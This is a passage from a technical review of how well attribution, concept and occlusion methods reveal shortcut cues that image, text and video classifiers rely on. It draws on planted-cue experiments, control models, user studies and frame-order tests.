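Suppose a coloured square covers 2% of a clip and receives 30% of the attribution. That is 15 times what an even map would give it, which shows that the map singles out the square but not that the model uses it. Now suppose the square receives 10% on the same clips when the method is applied to a negative control, a model known not to use the square. That is still five times its share, so something other than the model's reliance must be raising the attribution, perhaps the square's sharp edges or strong colour. The 30% should therefore be compared with the control's 10% rather than with the 2% expected from an even map.

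Several models of each kind are needed, because networks trained from different random starting weights produce different maps. If the square's share ranges from 8% to 12% across ten negative controls, a share of 30% is good evidence of reliance, but it is not if the controls range from 3% to 35%. A share above a chosen threshold, say 20%, counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the fraction of positive controls above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of negative controls above it. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

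Average drop and similar measures need no mask, but they are a poor substitute for measures that do. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tried them on deliberately useless maps of 1,000 photographs. A map set to 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real maps on average drop and on a composite measure that includes it. They then placed geometric shapes of six classes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that the correct region was known. Of the measures they compared, average drop had the lowest correlation with how closely a map matched the shape.

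In those images, every class has the same mix of backgrounds, so a network cannot use the background to predict the class. Networks with about 99% accuracy on these images serve as negative controls for background cues, and Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution on the background as an error. The mask is a less certain guide to what the network does use, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and an accurate map would then leave most of the triangle blank.

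### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms in images

Adebayo and colleagues based their 2022 evaluation on both kinds of control. They tested a small convolutional network and the larger ResNet-50 on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. The models sorted the hand X-rays into five classes by estimated bone age. The planted cues were the hospital tag, stripes and background blur described earlier, each tied to one class.

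They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They also tested TCAV, the image method that Video-TCAV extends, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given test image.

They defined three measures for the attribution maps. All use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when the images are identical.

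- The known-cue measure compares a positive control's map with the cue's mask, on an image that contains the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of a positive and a negative control on an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who sees only ordinary images would notice nothing unusual about the faulty model.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps on an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the map looks the same whether or not the model uses the cue. A variant compares the negative control's map directly with the mask.

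The known-cue measure and the false-alarm variant together allow the comparison from the coloured-square example. Each cell in the table gives the similarity between the map and the tag's mask, first for models that use the tag and then for models that ignore it.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
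| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The scores for models that use the tag look encouraging, especially for dogs, but the differences from models that ignore it are much less so. These differences range from 0.09 to 0.21 for bone age and from 0.01 to 0.13 for knees. For dogs, the plain gradient map resembles the mask more closely when the model ignores the tag. Guided backpropagation has the highest score in all three tasks for models that use the tag, but it also has the highest for models that ignore it. This is consistent with its resemblance to an edge detector, noted earlier, since a printed tag has many edges.

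SSIM may also give some maps inflated scores. It treats two blank patches as identical, so a nearly blank map scores well against a mostly blank mask. This could favor methods that produce sparse, clean maps. Attribution share would be easier to interpret than SSIM.

When the tag was absent from the image, the cause-for-concern scores were between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the faulty models' maps did look different from the normal ones. Two normal models may also produce different maps, and without knowing how similar those maps usually are, one cannot tell whether 0.37 is unusually low. A practitioner with a single model has no other model's maps to compare with.

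The background blur was harder to find than the tag or the stripes. All four attribution methods did poorly at indicating that a model relied on it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A map that marks the background also gives a viewer no obvious reason to think of blur, since it shows where the evidence is but not which property of that region matters.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. It did not detect reliance on the blur. When they supplied only legitimate clinical concepts, its scores for faulty and normal models did not differ significantly for any of the three cues. Influence functions ranked more images containing the cue among the top training images when the model relied on it. This worked for all three cues, but someone has to choose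 a test image that contains the cue and then recognise what the top-ranked images have in common.

### What people conclude from the explanations

People may overlook useful evidence in a map or notice patterns that the similarity scores do not capture, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew that the model might rely on spurious cues. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People in the control condition saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

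| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, normal model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty models. The SmoothGrad maps helped somewhat, since the median rating was one point lower for faulty models in both groups. But that lower rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical user was unsure about a model that relied on a planted cue.

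TCAV's advantage may come partly from how it presents its results. It gives a score for each named concept, so a person who sees a high score for "tag" doesn't have to notice a bright spot and work out what it is. Someone else must already have thought of the tag and collected examples of it.

The study supports using attribution to check whether a model relies on a specific, visible cue that is already suspected, using images that contain it. It gives little support for browsing maps to find unsuspected problems, and none for treating clean maps as evidence that a model has no shortcuts. The study used only still images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings extend to other kinds of data. They also did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion, which are among the most common methods for video.

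*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reached a more favourable result. It tested five explanation methods and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, on chest X-rays with three kinds of artificial confounder planted in them. Attri-Net and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, performed best and reliably identified the faulty models. The two studies tested different methods, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that attribution methods should be judged individually rather than as a group.

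### In text, the best method depends on the model

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a planted-cue test on text that shows how much such verdicts depend on details. They took three datasets of film reviews and online comments and enlarged each by 20% with copies of real examples containing special tokens. The tokens determined the label of each altered copy, whatever the text said. There were three kinds of shortcut:

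- A single token gives the label.
- A token gives the label only if a second token also appears.
- Two tokens appear together, and their order gives the label.

The models were BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (a recurrent network). After training on the mixed data, they correctly classified at least 99.7% of the examples in fully synthetic test sets. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same sets, which is chance. This confirms that the models trained on mixed data used the planted tokens and that nothing else in those texts predicted the labels.

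If the shortcut has k tokens, precision is the share of them among the k highest-scoring tokens, averaged over all examples. These are the results on short film reviews:

| Method | BERT: single, context, order | LSTM: single, context, order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Gradient, vector mean | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
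| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

The length of the gradient vector identifies shortcut tokens almost perfectly for BERT but finds only about half the tokens in two-token shortcuts for the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input works well for the LSTM but poorly for BERT. LIME is never the best method for BERT but works fairly well for both models. On longer reviews, its precision for two-token shortcuts falls to between 0.66 and 0.80.

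The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A network represents each token as a long vector, so the gradient for a token is also a vector and has to be reduced to a single score. Taking its length gives 0.99 for BERT's single-token shortcut, while averaging its components gives 0.41, because positive and negative components cancel. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why another study, which averaged the components, found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. Video methods involve similar choices, since a pixel has three colour values and a region has many pixels in many frames. Papers that report results for "gradients" without saying how they combined these values omit a choice that can decide the outcome.

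The choice of baseline also affects integrated gradients. Replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token raised precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.29 to 0.71. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little.

Methods with similar precision can differ in how far down the ranking someone would have to read to find the whole shortcut. For token order in online comments, two ways of reducing the LSTM's gradient to one score per token had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60). But finding both tokens in the shortcut meant reading an average of 13 tokens down the ranking with one and 21 with the other. The method that needed 21 evidently ranked one token near the top and the other much lower.

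The results come from one training run per model, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The study also measures detection but not false alarms, so a method that highlighted every unusual token in every model would have scored very well. The models trained on the original data could have served as rough negative controls, but Bastings and colleagues used them only to check that the synthetic labels were unpredictable without the shortcut.

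### How common a cue must be

Several image studies have varied how often the cue accompanies its class. One of them, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, uses maps of training images because a map of a test image cannot mark a cue that is missing from it. In its example, a red square accompanied sheep in the training photographs, and the network then mistook a sheep without a square for a cow. Grad-CAM marked the sheep. That map may have been accurate, but it did not show that the network relied on the square to recognize sheep.

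*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* instead asks which parts of which training images influenced the prediction. If L is the model's error on an image and θ stands for its weights, the influence of a training image on a test image is

S = cos(∇_θ L(test image), ∇_θ L(training image))

A positive S means that a small training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels gives the map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the map marked the square.

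The paper's next test of the method used only the dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The share of dog images with a coloured patch in the lower right corner ranged from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and a new network was trained for each step. As the share of patched dogs rose, networks increasingly mistook ships with a patch for dogs, and more of the strongest attribution fell inside the patch. Networks still recognised dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. Adding the patch to ships therefore revealed the shortcut at a much lower share of patched dogs than removing it from dogs.

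The rising attribution is harder to interpret. Each point is based on five test images and ten training images for each. When few dogs have a patch, the selected training images may contain fewer patches to mark. Training networks with the same number of patches in every class would show how much of the rise comes from the model's reliance on the patch.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, used a cue that moves. They put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs in a set of zebras and horses. Clustering whole maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would probably have split the watermark into four patterns, one for each corner. Their method instead uses a segmentation model to find named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and computes

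ā_i = Σ_p M_i(p) A(p) / Σ_p M_i(p)

where A(p) is the attribution of pixel p and M_i(p) is 1 inside part i and 0 outside it. This is the average attribution per pixel, so large parts don't win merely by being large. The parts are then ranked within each image and the ranks averaged over images.

With layer-wise relevance propagation, the watermark stood out clearly once at least 15% of the zebras in the training set had one. The two classes are the same size and no horse had a watermark, so at 15%, labeling every image with a watermark a zebra and every other image a horse would be right for 57.5% of the training images. The watermark was a weak cue overall, even though every image with one was a zebra.

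Hinns and Martens measured how much the classifier relied on the watermark by comparing its accuracy on test images with and without one. The two accuracies stayed fairly close until more than 25% of the training zebras had a watermark. Above 25%, the gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, while the watermark's average rank among the 12 parts improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. Hinns and Martens conclude that the summaries can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does.

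This is true of the accuracy test they used, but that test is not very sensitive, because a network that already recognises nearly all unmarked zebras can gain little accuracy from a watermark. A conflict test, with watermarks pasted onto horses, might have exposed the shortcut as early as the maps did. The networks trained with few watermarks provide a rough negative control, since they processed the same watermarked test images and ranked the mark lower.

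The study also depends on knowing what to look for. Hinns and Martens included "watermark" in the list of parts for the segmentation model to find. Without it, the table would have had no row for the watermark.

They also applied the method to a dataset of still photographs of actions, in which climbers appear on rock walls and divers underwater. They trained one network on these photographs and a second, using random cropping and flipping, on a version that included some unusual settings. The second network gave more weight to the person in all three classes shown, and generally less to rock, water and sea. These differences are in the expected direction, but neither network is a clean control, because the second still trained on many photographs with the usual settings, and the cropping and flipping could also have changed its maps.

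### Falling attribution as a warning sign

If a model starts to rely on a new cue, its reliance on the legitimate features should fall, and an auditor could in principle notice the fall without knowing about the cue. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hide and Seek* on CelebA (celebrity faces) and COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes). They added a block of colour to between 0% and 100% of the training images, always in the same place and with one colour for each class. They trained a network at each of 11 levels in this range and measured its average attribution to real concepts, such as "eyeglasses" or "blond hair".

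The paper's own method, Hide and Seek, is a form of occlusion. A vision-language model finds images that show a concept and locates the concept in them. The method then hides that region and records the change in the classifier's output. The paper compares it with TCAV and three versions of PCBM, which fits a simpler model that predicts the classifier's output from concept scores. As the networks came to rely on the block, their accuracy on images without it fell. With a good method, attribution to real concepts should therefore correlate positively with this accuracy.

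| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Hide and Seek is the only method with a significant positive correlation on both datasets. TCAV's correlations are not significant (p = 0.42 and p = 0.20). With 11 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. A single extreme network can also have a large effect on the correlation. One PCBM version gave its highest attributions on faces when every training image had a block and accuracy on clean images had collapsed.

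TCAV failed here, as it did in the earlier X-ray experiment. In both experiments, it had no concept for the planted cue, and its scores for other concepts did not reliably indicate a problem. Neither experiment shows that TCAV would miss the coloured block if given examples of it.

The success of Hide and Seek is also limited evidence that the methods can detect a shortcut, because Tokas and colleagues did not check whether any method highlighted the block. A fall in attribution to glasses and hair might suggest that the network relies on something else, but an auditor would not know what. The auditor would also need a comparable network without the shortcut to notice the fall.

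### Comparing three models across a dataset

Some cues have no outline that one could draw as a mask. A network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, and the evidence may be spread over much of the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR that compares three networks:

1. The audited network predicts the label and may have learned a shortcut.
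2. The reference network predicts the same label, but its training data is balanced, so that the suspected attribute says little about the label.
3. The attribute network predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex.

OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. If the audited network uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's. But all three rankings might agree simply because every network attends to the centre of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the reference network can explain:

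ρ = (r_TA − r_TR r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²))

Here r_TA is the correlation between the rankings of the audited and attribute networks, r_TR is that between the audited and reference networks, and r_AR is that between the attribute and reference networks. Suppose r_TR is 0.6 and r_AR is 0.5. If r_TA is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the audited and attribute networks' shared resemblance to the reference explains all of the correlation between them. If r_TA is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72.

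The main test on photographs used CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the suspected attribute. The audited network's training set had 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours and only 25 people in each of the other two groups, a match rate of 99.5%. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the network and the regions. It was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays in which sex was similarly tied to a lung condition, and 0.89 for brain scans in which sex was tied to Alzheimer's disease.

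Achara and colleagues then reduced the match rate in steps to 60%. As the cue became less reliable, the partial correlation fell, becoming negative on faces and moving towards zero on X-rays. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose. The simple correlation between the audited and attribute networks was much less informative.

The results also show that two networks can encode an attribute almost equally well but differ greatly in how much they use it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of one audited face network with an AUC of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and from those of the reference network with an AUC of 0.972. The audited network relied on gender far more.

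OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. Achara and colleagues used these maps to weaken one face network's features in shortcut-related regions and strengthen them in task-related ones. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Maps with their values moved to other locations gave 21.1% on average. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation itself that the maps had found the right regions. But on chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst-served group rose by about four percentage points for one network and fell by about one for another.

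OSCAR's test probably overstates the significance of the correlations, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. The Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 has only 7 × 7 = 49 cells for an image of this size, and the face and X-ray tests used at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions take their values from the same few cells.

A single ranking for the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, computes the partial correlation for each image and groups images with similar contribution maps. Across five image datasets, including faces, birds, chest X-rays and skin lesions, the groups had different spatial patterns and error rates. An auditor can inspect the groups with the highest error rates first.

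The maps are easy to misread because a region can appear bright when both networks rank it unusually low. A region's contribution is the product of two standardised values, one for the audited network and one for the attribute network. If both networks rank a region much lower than the reference predicts, with values of −1.5 each, the product is +2.25, the same as if both had ranked it much higher, with values of +1.5.

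Both methods need labels for the suspected attribute, so they can find where a model's evidence for hair colour overlaps with evidence for gender only if someone already suspects that gender is a shortcut. OSCAR also needs roughly aligned images, so that a given region shows the same thing in each. Cropped faces and chest X-rays meet this condition, but ordinary video clips seldom do.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a cue

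In most of these tests the researchers knew the cue and used that knowledge to draw its mask, add its name to a list, collect examples of it or train a network to predict it. They were therefore testing confirmation, where the auditor has one hypothesis, knows where to look and can choose clips that contain the cue. If the map marks the cue, the auditor can settle whether the model uses it by editing the cue and checking the prediction.

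Discovery is harder, for three reasons. The first is that the auditor has to look at a clip that contains the cue. If the cue appears in 1% of the clips in a class, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing it. The horse watermark appeared in about a fifth of the photographs, so a random sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including it.

False alarms also accumulate when the auditor considers many possible cues. If a method has a 5% false-alarm rate for each candidate, and the model uses none of 20 independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A rate that is acceptable for confirming one suspicion can make a general search nearly worthless unless a follow-up test takes little effort.

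Finally, the auditor has to identify the cue from the region the map highlights. This is easy for a watermark, but if the map highlights the background, the classifier could be using blur, colour, texture or the scene itself. If it highlights a golfer, the classifier could be using the swing or the shirt.

The horse watermark shows that people have found shortcuts with attribution methods, but not how often they do. The user study comes closer to measuring that, and its participants mostly failed. Experts with more time, tools for grouping attribution maps and the freedom to edit images might do considerably better.

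### The evidence from video

No published study appears to have tested whether attribution methods find a planted cue in video classifiers, as Adebayo and colleagues did for still images. Such a study would train some video classifiers to rely on a planted cue and others not to, confirm the difference from their behaviour, and then score several attribution or occlusion methods on both groups. The box-based tests described earlier do not use models with a known shortcut, and Temporal Shape has a known true cue but no planted spurious one.

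LAB4CATS comes closer to a direct check. It compares Grad-CAM volumes (maps over space and time) with the path of a known target, and the two did not fully match. This is weak evidence because the project is preliminary student work. The mismatch also has at least two possible explanations. The network may have used only part of the path, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to follow it.

A map's coarseness alone can greatly affect its score. Suppose a logo of 32 × 32 pixels appears in three frames of a 16-frame clip with frames of 224 × 224 pixels, occupying about 0.4% of the clip. Suppose also that a Grad-CAM map has two time steps and 7 × 7 cells, and the logo fits exactly inside one cell and one time step. If the network relies only on the logo, the map may correctly place all its attribution in that cell. But stretching the map to the clip's length spreads this attribution evenly over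 eight frames, so only 3/8 of it, or 37.5%, falls inside the logo's mask. A map with the same 7 × 7 cells but separate scores for each frame could get 100%. Grad-CAM would score lower because its map is coarser in time, not because of the network, so each method needs its own negative control.

Video also adds ways for a method to look successful by accident. In the VideoMamba tests, Layer-CAM usually gave its highest frame score to the first frame. If someone planted a title card there, Layer-CAM would probably appear to find it in most clips, whether or not the network used it. A logo in the middle of the picture would similarly favour methods that tend to mark the centre. Varying the cue's timing and position between clips would expose both problems.

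Xu and colleagues trained two networks on moving digits, and only one of the networks relies heavily on colour. They are nearly the pair needed for a direct test. But the colour belongs to the moving digit, so a mask of the cue would also cover the true motion, and an attribution map could mark the right pixels because of either the colour or the motion. Putting a coloured square in a corner away from the digit would avoid this. It would also be the easiest case, so success would show only that a method can find a cue that stays in one place and is visible in every frame.

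## Shortcuts that have no fixed place in the frame

Attribution maps work well for a shortcut such as a coloured square in a corner, because the cue is a set of pixels that an auditor can outline and delete. A classifier can also rely on cues that are not sets of pixels, such as the order of two frames or the compression format of a file. The map still distributes the class score over pixels in these cases, so it marks some of them even though none are the cue.

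Two hypothetical classifiers for "opening a door" both look for frame A, which shows the door shut, and frame B, which shows it open. The first classifier outputs 1 if A comes before B. The second outputs 1 if the clip contains both frames in any order, so it also labels a closing door as opening.

| Clip | Order classifier | Presence classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
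| B only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B, A | 0 | 1 |

A method that scores frames by removing them uses only the first four rows, where the classifiers agree, so it must produce the same map for both. Shapley values, for example, give each frame 1/2. The classifiers differ only in the last row, where all the frames are kept but their order is changed.

A shortcut cue can also fill the whole clip. If every frame carries faint traces of one video encoder, an accurate attribution map may spread its scores over the entire frame, and a viewer will find nothing suspicious.

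### A short segment of a long activity

Researchers use some datasets of videos several minutes long to test whether a model can combine events that are far apart in time. A classifier could succeed without doing so by recognising a single telling step. Strafforello (2024), in *Rethinking the objectives of computer vision systems*, includes a study, first published in 2023, of whether people can do the same. It covers Breakfast (people preparing one of ten breakfast dishes or drinks), CrossTask (instructional videos) and LVU (film clips).

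The annotations suggest that they can. In Breakfast, 70.8% of the annotated steps occur in only one activity, and in CrossTask 89.5% do. Frying a pancake, for example, occurs in only one Breakfast activity, while pouring milk occurs in four.

In the experiment, 167 online workers chose labels from a list. One group watched full videos and another watched single segments, with about 12 votes for each video or segment. A full video got the label that the majority chose, while in the segment condition the video got its label from the segment whose voters agreed most. For one video of scrambled eggs, 67% of voters mistook an early segment for fried eggs, but 86% recognised a later one, so the later segment determined the video's label.

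| Task | Videos | Accuracy, full video | Accuracy, one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 30 | 93.33% | 90.0% |
| CrossTask | 36 | 100% | 97.2% |
| LVU, relationship between characters | 9 | 88.89% | 88.89% |
| LVU, scene | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| LVU, way of speaking | 10 | 80% | 60% |

The gaps on Breakfast and CrossTask are one video each. Samples this small could easily hide a real advantage of several points for the full videos. The LVU labels are also unreliable, because a label such as "husband and wife" may fit only two of the people on screen.

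Some segments are easier to recognise than others. On Breakfast, 54.47% of the individual votes on segments were correct, compared with 76.36% for the selected segments and 86.78% for full videos. The selection doesn't use the true label, so a classifier could in principle do something similar. The first two segments of the videos received 63.57% of the "I am not sure" votes. Strafforello suggests that a dish is easiest to recognise when it is nearly finished.

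The study shows that the cue is present in the data, but not that any classifier uses it. In another experiment in the same thesis, a version of I3D reached 89.84% on Breakfast from 64 short pieces of each video, but only 79.81% when trained on shuffled pieces. Extracting features from each piece separately, without shuffling, gave 83.70%. The network therefore benefited from seeing the surrounding pieces, which people mostly did not need.

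Researchers still use these datasets to test long-term understanding. *MoMa* (2025) reports 95.1% on Breakfast from 32 frames and 96.9% from 64. Breakfast has 1,712 videos totalling 77 hours, so 32 frames is about one every five seconds. Because these frames cover the whole video, the result doesn't show that one segment would be enough. *Temporal-Oriented Recipe for Transferring Large Vision-Language Model to Video Understanding* (2025) also lists Breakfast and LVU as long-term test sets. No later study appears to have repeated the human experiment. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025) proposes a more general measure. For example, a dataset's bias towards single frames is the score of the best model that receives only single frames. Like the human study, this measure describes the dataset and not a particular classifier.

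Attribution is more likely to reveal this cue than the others in this section, because the segment occurs at a particular time. A map with one score per frame could mark the frying of the pancake, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier needed the rest of the video. Truncating the videos would help test this. If accuracy hardly falls when the classifier receives only one segment of each video, the classifier doesn't need long-range information for those labels. A large fall is harder to interpret, since a network trained on whole videos may do badly on any short clip. Inserting a pancake segment into a video of someone making coffee would be a stricter test, because the segment and the rest of the video would indicate different labels.

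It is debatable whether recognising pancakes from the frying is a shortcut. It is a sound way to name the dish, but it becomes a shortcut when someone takes the score as evidence that the model can follow a long sequence of events.

### The order of frames

A classifier can ignore the order of events when it matters, or memorise an order that doesn't matter. For example, people add milk to coffee before or after the sugar, and a network trained on only one of these orders may fail on the other.

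In *Video BagNet*, Strafforello, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied the second error by limiting how many frames a network can combine. They started from 3D ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer draws on 217 frames at a time. By shortening filters along the time axis and removing some pooling, they made versions limited to 1, 9, 17 or 33 frames. They also widened the layers to keep about 46 million parameters. Each network ends by averaging its features over time, which discards their order, so the nine-frame version can use order only within nine frames.

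In one synthetic test, a handwritten digit moves in two directions, one after the other. The pair of directions determines the class: vertical and horizontal, vertical and diagonal, or horizontal and diagonal. In training, each pair always appears in the same order. One test set keeps that order, and the other reverses it half the time.

All the networks did well with the familiar order. With reversals, 3D ResNet-50 scored about 66%, whether each movement lasted 16, 32 or 64 frames. That is close to the score it would get if it classified every familiar clip correctly and guessed among three classes on the rest (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67). The nine-frame version scored above 98.5% throughout, while the 17-frame and 33-frame versions did poorly in some settings.

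The explanation depends on how often the network's window covers both movements at once. If each movement lasts d frames and a window of r frames slides forward one frame at a time, the share of windows that contain only one movement is

2(d − r + 1) / (2d − r + 1), for r up to d + 1

For movements of 32 frames, the share is 86% with a window of 9 frames, 67% with 17 and 0% with 33. The real networks move their windows in larger steps, but the same principle applies. Networks with a low share did badly on reversed clips.

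3D ResNet-50 and the nine-frame network could serve as approximate positive and negative controls for reliance on frame order, but nobody appears to have used them to test attribution methods. A pixel map would probably highlight the moving digit for both networks.

The evidence from real video is less direct. Strafforello and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on MultiTHUMOS, a set of about 400 sports videos in which the task is to name all the short actions that occur. The scores are mean average precision:

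| Frames the network can combine | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.60% |
| 9 | 30.21% |
| 17 | 28.97% |
| 33 | 26.37% |
| More than 100 (3D ResNet-50) | 22.45% |

A little temporal context helps a great deal, but more hurts. Sensitivity to order is only one possible reason, because the real videos weren't reordered. The paper mentions the varying durations of actions as another. The actions in the task are also short, so they hardly require long context. The claim about order therefore depends on the results from the moving digits.

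Shuffling the frames tests for the opposite error, and recent studies have applied it mostly to video language models. *What Happens When* (2025) found that the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision still do well on existing benchmarks when the frames are shuffled. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling changed the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL on one dataset from 0.2449 to 0.2506, while vision-only networks lost much of their accuracy. The paper goes too far in taking a similar result for Qwen3-VL as definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. A smile may be visible in any frame, so a model that can use order may not need to.

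The effect of shuffling frames depends heavily on the question. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting repeated events from 21.40% to 11.02%, but slightly raised its accuracy on questions that depend on whether a brief event is visible, from 28.89% to 29.63%. A test for order should therefore use clips that can't be solved without frame order. *TimeBlind* (2026) checked its questions for this by giving GPT-5 one random frame, no video, or shuffled frames, and accuracy was about chance in each case.

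Truncating a clip can reveal shortcuts that shuffling its frames misses. *EgoIntent* (2026) compared four models on 640 short steps of everyday activity. Only one did significantly better with ordered frames than with shuffled ones, by 2.38 points. Three did significantly better with the last frame alone than with the full clip, by 2.70 to 7.41 points. These three evidently got much of their accuracy from how things looked at the end, much as people recognised a breakfast from the finished dish. *EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two actions came first, and sometimes withholds the frames needed to answer. Models usually answered anyway once one of the actions was visible, so those answers can't have come from the order in the video.

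Shuffling single frames also breaks up the movement within each action, so accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the order of events. Swapping whole, intact segments is a better way to test whether a classifier has memorised that milk comes before sugar.

### Motion or appearance

Vasu and colleagues designed their pair of masks to separate motion from appearance, which a single map can't do. The appearance mask M_a covers the pixels of each frame, and the motion mask M_m covers whole frames. Some of their networks have two outputs, one for the verb ("put down") and one for the noun ("plate"). For these, the method minimises

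−log p_noun(x̂) − log p_verb(x̂) + λ_A area(M_a) + λ_M area(M_m) + λ_S rough(M_a) + λ_D mean[M_a (1 − M_m)]

Here x̂ is the clip after blurring the pixels outside M_a and replacing the frames outside M_m with the nearest kept frame. The first two terms preserve the network's original noun and verb predictions. The area terms penalise a mask only when it exceeds its budget, so it can be much smaller than the budget allows. The next term favours connected regions, and the last penalises appearance-mask pixels in discarded frames.

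To evaluate the masks, they computed one deletion score for pixels, using the noun's probability, and another for frames, using the verb's. Lower is better for both. With the TSM network on the EPIC-Kitchens-55 dataset, the pixel score was 0.10, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 for the alternatives, and the frame score was 0.21, compared with 0.50 and 0.62. The marked evidence clearly mattered to the network, but it was not always enough on its own. On Something-Something, keeping only the frames that the motion mask selected preserved TSM's prediction in just 13% of clips.

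These scores don't establish that one mask shows appearance and the other shows motion. The motion mask selects frames, and a frame can matter because of static content that appears only in that frame. If a title card fills one frame, replacing that frame removes the card, so the "motion" mask will keep the frame. The noun and verb terms also affect both masks. At the end of the optimisation, the noun term influenced the motion mask about as strongly as the verb term did, with a median ratio of 1.23.

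Something-Something has no separate noun and verb labels, so for this dataset the method rewards the motion mask for resembling the amount of optical flow in each frame. In a test on 50 clips, the correlation between mask and flow was 0.37 with this reward and −0.21 without it. The reward therefore biases the mask towards moving frames, which is a drawback when looking for shortcuts because the network may be relying on a still frame.

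Vasu and colleagues present shortcut auditing as one use of the method, but their evaluation includes no model with a known shortcut. Their example comes from 200 kitchen clips in another dataset, EGTEA Gaze+, of which TSM labelled five as "wash". The motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of the eight frames in these clips, while the network's confidence in the verb averaged 0.895. They suggest that TSM may recognise washing from a sink or running water, but note that the mask alone doesn't prove this.

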